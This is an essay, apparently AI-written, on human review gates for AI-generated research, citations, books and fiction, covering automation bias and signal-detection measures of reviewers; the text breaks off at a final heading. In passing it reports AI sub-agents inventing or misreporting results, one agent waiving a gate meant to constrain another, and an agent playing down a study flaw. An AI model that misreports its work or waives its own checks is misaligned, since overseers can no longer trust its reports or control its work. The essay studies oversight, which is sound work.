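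Zhu and colleagues conclude that gates and fixed code each contribute independently. Failures fell in both rows, so the gates may well have helped, but the result is too weak to establish that they did. If refusals counted as successes here, as they did in the main experiment, the scoring also favoured the gates. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the two features strengthen each other, which they call exploratory. That suggestion rests on a gap of ten percentage points, or two runs in twenty.

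It is also unclear how fixed code helps. Data handling was the most serious defect in only one run under each system, so the model's own code did as well as fixed code on this measure. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless take the result as confirmation that fixed code is reliable. Perhaps fixed code mainly gives the model cleaner results to describe, so fewer mismatches end up in the text.

An earlier paper, *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), makes the comparison harder to interpret. It reports 14 runs of a version with only two gates. When the model received an audit and a statistical profile of the dataset, 87% of the questions it proposed were feasible, before any gatekeeper had chosen among them. When it received only the dataset's name and a broad description, 41% were. The gap was almost the same in the later experiment, where the graders judged 83% of HLER runs and 37% of the comparison system's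 runs feasible. According to the later paper, both systems should have had the profile. Either grading a whole study is much stricter than grading a question, or the comparison system lacked some information in addition to the gates.

### Who kept the gates

Zhu and colleagues call the gatekeepers human principal investigators, but do not identify them or report how many there were. They also did not measure how long gatekeepers spent at a gate, what they looked at, or whether two of them would have agreed. They placed the gates where they expected automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, to do the most damage, but it is unknown whether the gatekeepers resisted it.

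AI may also have done some of the checking. The paper mentions "gate-specific approval agents" that ran only in HLER, but it doesn't describe what they did. If these agents screened the work or recommended a decision, part of the gates' effect came from AI review. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of the whole workflow, and the data can't support as much credit for human attention as the title implies.

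A gate did work in one of its cases. The system proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, using city residents as a comparison group. This design assumes that inflammation in the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the scheme. A standard test in the fixed code showed that the groups had already diverged before the scheme began. In early drafts, the AI played down this problem and tried to fix it by restricting the sample. Later reviews treated it as more serious, and the gatekeeper refused to approve the study at the last gate.

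The study had passed the first gate because its question was reasonable. The flaw then appeared in a test result, so a person could reject the paper without guessing. In the failed agent runs discussed earlier, the agents often had similar evidence but carried on.

### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for how much of a researcher's oversight should go into the gate on one block of work, such as data preparation, and how much into general supervision of the project. The share for the gate is

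λ* = (1/ψ_A) · ln(χ · n · ψ_A / ψ_Z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ* is the best share of oversight to spend at the gate, between 0 and 1. The rest goes to general supervision.
- n is the number of candidate outputs the agent generates for the block before selecting one.
- χ describes how the quality of those candidates varies. A high value means that they are all similar, and a low value means that a few are much better than the rest.
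- ψ_A is how productive a unit of effort is at the gate.
- ψ_Z is how productive the same effort is in general supervision.

The formula follows from assuming that general supervision multiplies quality by exp(ψ_Z(1 − λ)) and that the burden of sorting through and combining candidates multiplies it by exp(−χ·n·e^(−ψ_A·λ)). Effort at the gate shrinks this burden, but each extra unit shrinks it by less. The best split is where moving a little more effort to the gate gains as much quality as it loses by reducing general supervision.

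For example, suppose χ is 2, the agent produces five candidates, and both kinds of oversight have a productivity of 3. The gate's share is ln(10)/3, or about 77%. With only one candidate, it falls to 23%. If the gate becomes twice as productive, the share for five candidates drops from 77% to 50%, because less effort achieves the same result. If χ·n·ψ_A is no larger than ψ_Z, the block should have no gate.

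Nobody has measured any of this model's quantities, and some of its advice follows directly from how the equations are written. For instance, the recommended gate effort rises when candidates are more alike only because χ multiplies the burden. The model also has no separate hit rate or false alarm rate. A reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad is included in ψ_A, so a team that doesn't know its hit rate can't use the formula to set a schedule. The general advice to pay more attention at the gate when an AI model produces many alternatives seems reasonable and doesn't depend on the exact form of the equations.

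The model also predicts that HLER should help most with data least familiar to the AI. As a rough measure of familiarity, Zhu and colleagues counted mentions of each dataset in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The failure rate fell by 72 percentage points on the Qing registers, which had two mentions, and by 52 points on UK Biobank, which had 18,601. But it fell least, by 44 points, on the retirement survey, which had 5,175. With 25 runs per system on each dataset, these results fit the prediction only loosely.

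### Experts who knew the problem

A gatekeeper who sees dozens of studies can't know every subject well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose reviewers who knew the subjects they were grading. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

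The agents did all the engineering. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and argued that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments had run properly, so a reviewer who checked only that the code worked would have found little wrong.

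The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and the limit of having only two papers. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. The two rejections show the kind of flaw an expert can find in technically complete work, but they can't establish how often agents fail at research.

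The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later raised. However, it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Since both papers deserved rejection, a tool that rejects everything would have looked just as good as the agents' own reviewer.

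A bad verdict from these reviews didn't stop the work, so none of them was a gate. The project's one gate was a rule that the agent couldn't start writing until it had explored the problem for 48 hours, but a sub-agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. A gate that one AI agent can waive for another offers little protection against mistakes that both are likely to make.

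More limited checks did better. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in the logs where a sub-agent had invented or misreported a result. The main agent was instructed to double-check its sub-agents' work and caught all five before the final draft. However, both final papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, an error that a script could have caught and that would have got them rejected without review.

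### When checking takes longer than the work

An AI-assisted counterexample about AdaBoost, a classic machine-learning method, survived expert checking. AdaBoost combines many weak rules into a strong one, giving more weight at each round to the examples that the last rule got wrong. In 2012 three researchers asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Erik Wang (2026) shows in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* that they sometimes don't, using a counterexample that GPT-5.4 Pro largely constructed.

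The construction took about two weeks and more than a hundred queries to produce, and over a month to verify. Claude Opus 4.6 criticised successive versions in fresh conversations, which reduced false claims of success but didn't catch every error. Erik Wang describes the human review as "extremely tedious", mainly because the models left gaps and ambiguities in a long argument that depended heavily on computer calculations.

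The paper's evidence is unusually good. One program checks sixteen mathematical statements using exact arithmetic, so rounding can't hide a mistake, and a second program repeats the main inequalities with different software. But both programs follow the same specification and would share any mistake in it. The paper therefore includes a table that matches each statement to the proof step that relies on it. Someone still has to compare each statement with its step, but can use the table to find them.

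This account covers only one project and does not count the errors each check found. It does show that a gate can take much longer than the five minutes in the earlier example. The review was still worthwhile, because the problem had been open for well over a decade and a false proof would have been worthless. Erik Wang thinks checking the proof took far less work than finding it unaided would have.

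In follow-up conversations, two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, helped reduce the example from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and shortened parts of the proof. Asking a model for a simpler version before review may be one of the better ways to save a reviewer's time, as long as the reviewer checks that version.

### Publication as a gate

Few papers get a month of checking before they appear. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. When the conference gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. With AI-produced research, reviewers may also lack the evidence they need. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems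 and found that only 38% came with any account of how someone had checked that the results were new.

The most direct measurements of what peer reviewers catch are old and come from medicine. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, who mentioned two on average. That year, William Baxt and colleagues reported that reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* missed about two-thirds of the ten major errors in a made-up manuscript. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues found that *British Medical Journal* reviewers typically noticed fewer than three of nine major errors.

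Those are hit rates of roughly 25% to 35%. In the worked example earlier, a gate with a hit rate of 35% took more time than it saved. The studies probably understate what reviewers noticed, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other six. They also predate language models, so peer review was already missing many errors before AI-generated text put more pressure on it.

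### Counting invented references

Invented references are a useful test of the publication gate because anyone can check whether a source exists. The best-documented count comes from GPTZero, which scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 with software that flags references it can't find online. People then checked the flagged references by hand, and the company confirmed that 100 were invented. The Indian Express' *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* reports that GPTZero excluded spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a person could plausibly have made. GPTZero's own page gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and lists 53 in another, which is why published reports disagree, but both figures are about 1% of the papers scanned. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it has an interest in the result, though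 it published the references for others to examine.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by hand. Sixty-six were entirely made up, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. In four, the main fault was a working identifier that led to a different paper, and another 29 had this as a secondary fault. Those links might have reassured a reviewer who clicked them. Two references still contained placeholder text, including an author called "Firstname Lastname". Spotting that takes no expertise, so the reviewers probably hadn't read the reference list.

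One person did this sorting, and the categories overlap. One of the references had also appeared in an early version of an unrelated preprint, which later corrected it. Ansari suspects that a model learned the false reference from there and repeated it. If so, people can trace some invented references to an earlier source, but correcting that source doesn't remove the copies.

Other fields have seen sharp increases. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found 20 papers with invented references at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. Most contained only a few, which makes them hard to find by reading. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30, in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, the field's largest affected conference, the number of confirmed references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in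 2026. One reference had the right title and venue for a real paper, but every author was wrong.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports the largest estimate, 146,932 invented references in 2025, and describes it as conservative. The audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and the PubMed Central archive. The estimate is about 36 times the total that Maxim Topaz's team found in a similar number of biomedical papers over a longer period. The two audits covered different material, and preprints usually haven't been peer reviewed. But the size of the gap also suggests that results depend heavily on how a study decides that a reference is invented, so comparisons between studies are less reliable than trends within one.

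Almost all of these figures count only the invented references that reviewers missed, so they can't show what share reviewers caught. Yin comes closer by comparing stages of publication, and concludes that preprint moderation and journals together remove only a fraction of invented references.

For court filings, the usual count has the opposite problem, because it includes only filings where a court noticed AI-invented material. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps this count in a database, which had grown to several hundred cases by the end of 2025. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the issue famous, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The other side couldn't find them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Courts have one advantage over conferences, which is that the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every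 citation.

### What the rules require

The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, both treat invented references as grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper. In practice there is room for discretion. NeurIPS responded to the GPTZero findings by saying that reviewers already had instructions to flag invented references and that one such error doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, according to Blasting News' *NeurIPS 2025* (2026). A paper with one bad reference may still have sound results, but the bad reference shows that nobody checked that part of the work.

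Journals mostly leave it to authors to check AI-assisted work. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has asked authors to disclose their use of AI and held them responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. Some preprint servers have narrowed what they accept. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. This keeps out unreviewed papers of a type that is easy to generate, but it relies on peer review at the same conferences and journals that let invented references through.

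Penalties may make authors more careful, but they work only if someone finds the error. Ansari therefore proposes an automatic check of every reference at submission. This work suits automation because most of it needs no judgement, and reviewers' time is better spent on the argument. The check has to compare the title and authors in each reference with the source, because a working link can lead to the wrong paper.

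An editor can also check a citation by asking the cited author, who can usually tell at once whether she wrote the paper. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson in March 2026 about an invented citation to her work. Writing to everyone in a reference list would be impractical, but writing to a few authors could settle the cases that a database search leaves in doubt.

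Even a perfect reference check wouldn't show whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. The GPTZero scan also didn't check the affected papers' results for errors. The Decoder notes that finding those would take fact-checking, which is much more work than searching for a title.

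## Gates in creative work, where some errors have no answer key

Anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Books and magazine articles contain many claims that can be checked this way, but their reviewers also have to judge whether a chapter contradicts an earlier one and whether the chapter is good.

A reviewer can check facts and quotations against a source, such as an interview recording or the book that the author quotes. The reviewer can also check consistency against what the author has already settled about names, dates, plot and the rules of an invented world. For quality and voice, there is nothing comparable to check against. An author can write down what she is aiming for, but someone still has to read the chapter and judge whether it achieves that.

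Expert agreement follows this division, but only loosely. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors marked faults in the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.75 on which texts had factual problems and 0.24 on which had problems of tone. But it was 0.73 on bias, which is surely a matter of judgement, and a different measure of agreement gave 0.18 or lower for every category.

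### False quotations that reached readers

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, contained invented quotations when it came out in May 2026. The New York Times found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations, according to The Indian Express' *Traces of AI embedded quotes found in famous fan-fiction writer's book*. One quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing a language model to a mirror, which she says she never did. NDTV's *Book About 'AI Truth' Exposed For Containing Fake AI-Hallucinated Quotes* reports that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said two quotations credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* do not appear there.

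Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, an essay for Fortune, says that 26 quotations in his book failed scrutiny. The book had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors had challenged its citations and caught obvious errors, such as dead links. He says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing, and that errors that read cleanly remained. This is his own account, and it explains altered quotations better than invented ones.

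If he is right, an early check of the quotations would not have been enough, because a later edit could change one that had already passed. The book lacked an effective gate after the last edit, where someone compared every quotation with its source. Checking its more than 400 citations at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, which is little time compared with fifteen months of editing.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list of fifteen books, ten of which did not exist but were attributed to real authors. The freelancer who wrote it told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the result. The list came in a syndicated supplement, and the Sun-Times had assumed that the supplier had edited it. The process lacked a gate requiring someone to search for each title, which would have taken perhaps fifteen minutes.

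In 2025 Wired withdrew a feature about couples who married inside the game Minecraft, after concluding that its freelance author had probably used AI to invent the story. The magazine admitted that it had published the piece without using two of its existing gates, a proper fact-check and a review by a senior editor.

Editing can also introduce errors. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, bestselling authors told Wired anonymously that large publishers had forced AI tools into their workflow and that this had led to hallucinated quotations. Anonymous complaints are hard to verify, but they are a reason to run the quotation check after the publisher's edits as well as the author's.

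### Contradictions inside a story

A continuity error is a statement that contradicts something the story has already established. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) also counts out-of-character behaviour and impossible events as continuity errors, because both contradict an established character or setting. Unresolved storylines are a separate kind of plot hole. They are harder to catch at a chapter gate, because an open storyline is an error only if the book ends without resolving it.

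Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave several models the same 2,000 story prompts, with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used another model to check the stories for contradictions. The checker found 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates were probably higher, because the checker found only 55% of the contradictions that the researchers had planted in a separate set of stories. Contradictions were most common in factual details and timelines. These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

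At Claude's measured rate, a 100,000-word novel would contain about five contradictions. It could easily contain more, because a longer book has more facts to contradict.

For most of the error types with reported positions, the original fact appeared a little over a fifth of the way through the story, and the contradiction appeared between a third and a half of the way through. The gap was widest for errors in geography, at 31% of the story's length, and only about 5% for slips in point of view. A reviewer can see a switch from "I" to "she" on the page, but needs the earlier chapter to notice that a town has moved.

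People did poorly when they relied on reading alone. Two professional web novelists searched 200 stories for 1,000 planted contradictions and found between 14% and 17% of them, depending on which of the paper's totals one uses. They found only about 7% of the errors in appearance, names and quantities, while the automatic checker found 62.5%. The novelists earned $1 a story and finished within two days, so each read about a hundred stories a day. A careful editor would surely do better, but appearance, names and quantities, which the novelists missed most often, are also the easiest details to keep in a list.

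### How a story bible makes consistency checkable

A story bible lists the characters, places, timeline and rules of a fictional world. Television writers used such documents long before language models existed. A style sheet does the same for spelling, hyphenation and capital letters. With a bible, a reviewer reading chapter 12 can check a date against its entry instead of having to remember it from chapter 2.

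Each entry should name its source chapter so that she can check the text if the entry looks wrong. A running summary is a poor substitute for these entries. *Narrative World Model* (2026), which describes a system that turns finished chapters into structured records, points out that summaries drop details that later matter to the plot.

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version. The system keeps facts that should never change, such as the rules of magic, apart from facts that do, such as who is injured. Before writing a scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. It sends a scene that contradicts the list back for repair, and if the repair fails, it records nothing from that scene. This last rule is worth copying because without it, a mistake in a discarded draft can become a fact that every later chapter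 has to match.

The evidence that the system reduces errors is mixed. Li, Yang and colleagues tested it on twenty stories per model, with a target of 3,000 words, and report a 79% lower error rate for Qwen3.5-Plus. Based on their published rates and word counts, there appears to have been one contradiction without the system and one with it, in a longer story. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much more convincing, since the count fell from about ten to one. Neither result shows how much of the benefit came from the record and how much from the repairs.

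Some systems also let the model revise finished chapters. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), the agent can fix an inconsistency in the current chapter or any earlier one. Any approved chapter it changes needs approval again.

Non-fiction needs the same kind of record. *What Failed*, an undated account of writing a business book with AI, describes 26 contradictions that had built up by the final edit. The same metric had different values in chapters 4 and 9, and one company was a startup in one chapter and a mid-sized business in another. Fixing the contradictions took several days. It recommends searching for key names and figures after every three or four chapters. This is a single case with no comparison, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

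### One chapter through the gate

Suppose a novel takes place on an island, and a model has drafted chapter 12, set in November 1987. Before judging the prose, the author lists the statements in the draft that could contradict earlier chapters and puts each one beside its entry in the story bible.

| Draft of chapter 12 | Story bible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nora takes the ferry to the mainland on 9 November | No ferries from 1 November to 1 March (chapter 5) | Contradiction |
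| Her brother drowned twenty months ago | He drowned in March 1986 (chapter 3) | Agrees |
| She tells a policeman that she has never left the island | She studied medicine on the mainland (chapter 4) | Contradiction |
| The policeman's name is Hale | No entry | New fact |

Nora is lying to the policeman, as the author intended. The author keeps the line and records the lie in the story bible, because a later session might otherwise "correct" it. The checker in *Lost in Stories* can't tell an intended lie from a mistake, since it treats every contradiction as an error.

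The ferry is a real mistake. The author could change the sailing season in chapter 5, but the ending needs an island that nobody can leave in winter, so she moves the trip to 27 October and sends the chapter back. With the new date, the brother died nineteen months ago, so on the second check a line that matched the bible before the repair is wrong. She corrects it, approves the chapter, and only then adds Hale to the bible.

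### What editors change, and whether they agree

The draft could pass all of these checks and still be badly written. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu studied what professional writers change in model-written prose (*Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 2024). Eighteen formally trained writers edited 1,057 paragraphs, mostly literary fiction, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They labelled 28% of their 8,035 edits as fixes for awkward wording, 20% for poor sentence structure, 18% for unnecessary exposition and 17% for clichés. The rest dealt with purple prose, vagueness and inconsistent tense. About three-quarters of the edits replaced text, and only 8% mainly added it.

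The text from all three models needed much the same repairs, but the editors disagreed about what to mark and how to fix it. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, while the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57, where 1 would be complete. All three writers objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", two because it was a cliché and one because it was redundant. One trimmed it, another wrote a new image and the third deleted it. The models are now two years old, so their habits may have changed, but editors probably still disagree.

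Shaib and colleagues found a similar pattern among copy-editors who marked passages in news articles. The overlap between the passages they marked ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, though some of that would happen by chance. When judging whether a whole text was "slop", meaning low-quality writing that seems to come from a machine, the editors agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A quality gate should therefore probably ask the reviewer to mark weak passages and explain what is wrong with them, because a bare pass or fail depends too much on who is reading.

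The result can reverse depending on who judges the writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 trained writers compete with models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked from prompts alone. After the researchers trained models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version in 62% of comparisons. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases. An author who sets up a quality gate should decide in advance which readers will judge the work.

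Even the author, the obvious judge of voice, may not notice how much of the model's style remains in a draft she has edited. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, and to write other texts alone. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by software that compares writing habits, but they remained closer to the model's. Participants still rated the edited drafts as no less typical of themselves than the texts they had written alone.

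The software may be measuring features that people don't care about. It also compared each edited draft with texts the same person had written for other tasks, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, an author's feeling that a chapter sounds like her is weak evidence that it does. She would do better to compare the chapter with a few pages she wrote without AI.

More editing doesn't necessarily help. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people made about 300 edit actions per abstract without improving its quality, and they tended to make the best abstracts worse. Scientific abstracts are far from fiction, but a novelist can also spoil a good paragraph by editing it too much. A gate on quality therefore needs a limit on rounds of revision. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) describes an automated translation process that allowed at most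 three rounds for each passage of about 300 words, because further rounds were expensive and gained little.

### Whether gates flatten creative work

A writer might object that so much checking produces a safer and duller book. A gate favors chapters that follow the plan, but good ideas often depart from it. A reviewer who has to justify every approval may also come to prefer sentences that nobody could fault.

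This risk is small when the gate covers quotations and ferry timetables, and larger when several people have to approve the prose. But some of the sameness comes from the model. Baumler and colleagues found that human editing restored some variety to the model's drafts, though the edited drafts still resembled one another more than texts people wrote alone.

Writers can also explore freely with AI between gates. In *AI's Greatest Weaknesses*, the novelist B.A. Bellec describes how he does this, though his is a single case. For two weeks he gave ChatGPT only his manuscript, and it kept suggesting changes that would have undone important scenes. He then wrote down his rules and the reasons behind fixed plot points, and uploaded them with the text. He now decides whether each session can explore new ideas, which he describes as opening "10 doors, or no doors". He can try any idea in the brainstorming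 file, but nothing enters the master copy without his approval.

Bellec also hides most of the master copy from the model, because it made more unwanted suggestions when given the whole book. But the model can't catch contradictions with chapters it wasn't given, so the author has to catch them or the bible has to supply the missing details.

The writer also has to be able to change the bible. The agent in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* works from an outline that stays fixed for the whole novel. That makes consistency easier to maintain, but it would work badly for a crime writer who realises in chapter 15 that someone else should be the murderer. She can change the entry, as long as she then rechecks every chapter that relied on it.

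## Why reviewers miss errors that are in front of them

The web novelists found only about one in six planted contradictions, even though everything they needed to spot them was on the page. A reviewer with such a low hit rate may be unable to tell wrong items from right ones, or may notice something odd and let it pass. More knowledge would help with the first problem and more suspicion with the second, but a team can't tell from its hit rate alone which problem it has.

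### Ability and readiness to flag

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, measures a reviewer's ability to tell wrong items from correct ones separately from their readiness to flag items. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong items look more suspicious on average, but some correct items look odd and some wrong ones look fine. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct items and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to flag, measured from the midpoint between the curves. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people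 who oversee AI.

Both numbers follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.842 and z(0.05) is about −1.645. A positive c means the reviewer tends to let items through, and a negative c means she tends to flag them.

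The reviewer in the earlier gate example caught 80% of wrong claims and flagged 5% of correct ones. Her d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and her c is about 0.40. Suppose a colleague catches 60% of wrong claims and flags only about 1.3% of correct ones. His d′ is also about 2.49, but his c is 0.99. He can tell wrong claims from correct ones just as well as she can, but he needs more evidence before he flags one.

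The better criterion depends on what mistakes cost. In the gate example, 5% of claims were wrong (p), catching an error saved 280 minutes (L − r), and a false alarm wasted 10 (k). The criterion that saves the most time is

c = (1/d′) · ln[(1 − p)·k / (p·(L − r))]

which comes to about −0.16. The table compares three reviewers who all have a d′ of 2.49. The last column subtracts the five minutes that each review takes.

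| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | c | Net saving per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 60% | 1.3% | 0.99 | 3.3 minutes |
| As in the gate example | 80% | 5% | 0.40 | 5.7 minutes |
| Best criterion for these costs | 92% | 14% | −0.16 | 6.6 minutes |

With these costs, it is worth flagging any claim that has more than about a 3% chance of being wrong. Few people would do this unprompted, because about three-quarters of the claims they flagged would be correct.

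Real reviewers may have much lower sensitivity. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, then saw an AI model's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a flag, participants caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, although c partly depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff. With the same sensitivity, catching 80% of the errors would have meant flagging about 39% of the correct scores, so asking these reviewers to be more suspicious would also have produced many more false alarms. Participants caught larger errors more often, detecting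 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

A reviewer may miss more errors because she has become less able to tell them from correct items, or because she has become more reluctant to flag anything. To find out which, a team needs to count the correct items she flags (false alarms) as well as the errors she misses. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that when sensitivity drops, hits fall and false alarms rise, but when a reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag, both fall. If false alarms are already close to zero, they can't fall much further, and the two problems look the same.

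The formula also fails when a reviewer has no false alarms, because z(0) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so zero false alarms in 100 correct items becomes a rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

### What makes a wrong answer look right

Automation bias is the best-documented reason reviewers miss errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Accepting a wrong date from a model's summary is a commission error. A reviewer who checks only the claims the model marked as uncertain, and misses a mistake in another claim, makes an omission error.

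The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment on commission errors, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time.

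Even the most experienced group therefore got more than half of these cases wrong. However, the gap overstates the harm from bad advice because it compares these cases with ones where the advice was right and probably helped. A fairer comparison would be with the same readers working alone. The AI was also simulated, and real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues also found that experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

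Anchoring can produce the same mistake even when the reviewer doesn't trust the machine. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. People had no reason to think the number was informative, but it still pulled their estimates towards it. A reviewer who reads a model's estimate before looking at the data is in a similar position, but the model's estimate is harder to set aside because it is usually sensible.

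Good prose is another misleading cue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists fluent style among the things people wrongly take as signs that a model's answer is accurate. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), participants who read ChatGPT's answers to programming questions overlooked wrong information in 39% of cases. They sometimes preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones because they were thorough and well written. The study didn't test the same mistakes in clumsy prose, so it can't show how many were missed because of style, but style is a plausible cause. Careless writing by a person is often a sign of careless work, so editors learn to slow down when the prose gets muddled. That habit doesn't help much with models, which write equally smoothly whether or not the facts are right.

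Citations work in a similar way when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The experiment measured trust, not missed errors, but it points to a likely reason why invented references pass so many reviewers, which is that a reference list looks like evidence that somebody has already checked.

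A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to see the problem. One video in *EduPanel* placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored it, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI flagged the mistake. The researchers planted only errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself, so the 44% hit rate doesn't include the effect of missing knowledge.

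People with less expertise benefit more from AI when it is right, but they also accept its errors more often. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Those answers are often the ones that most need a reviewer.

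### Forty heart sounds

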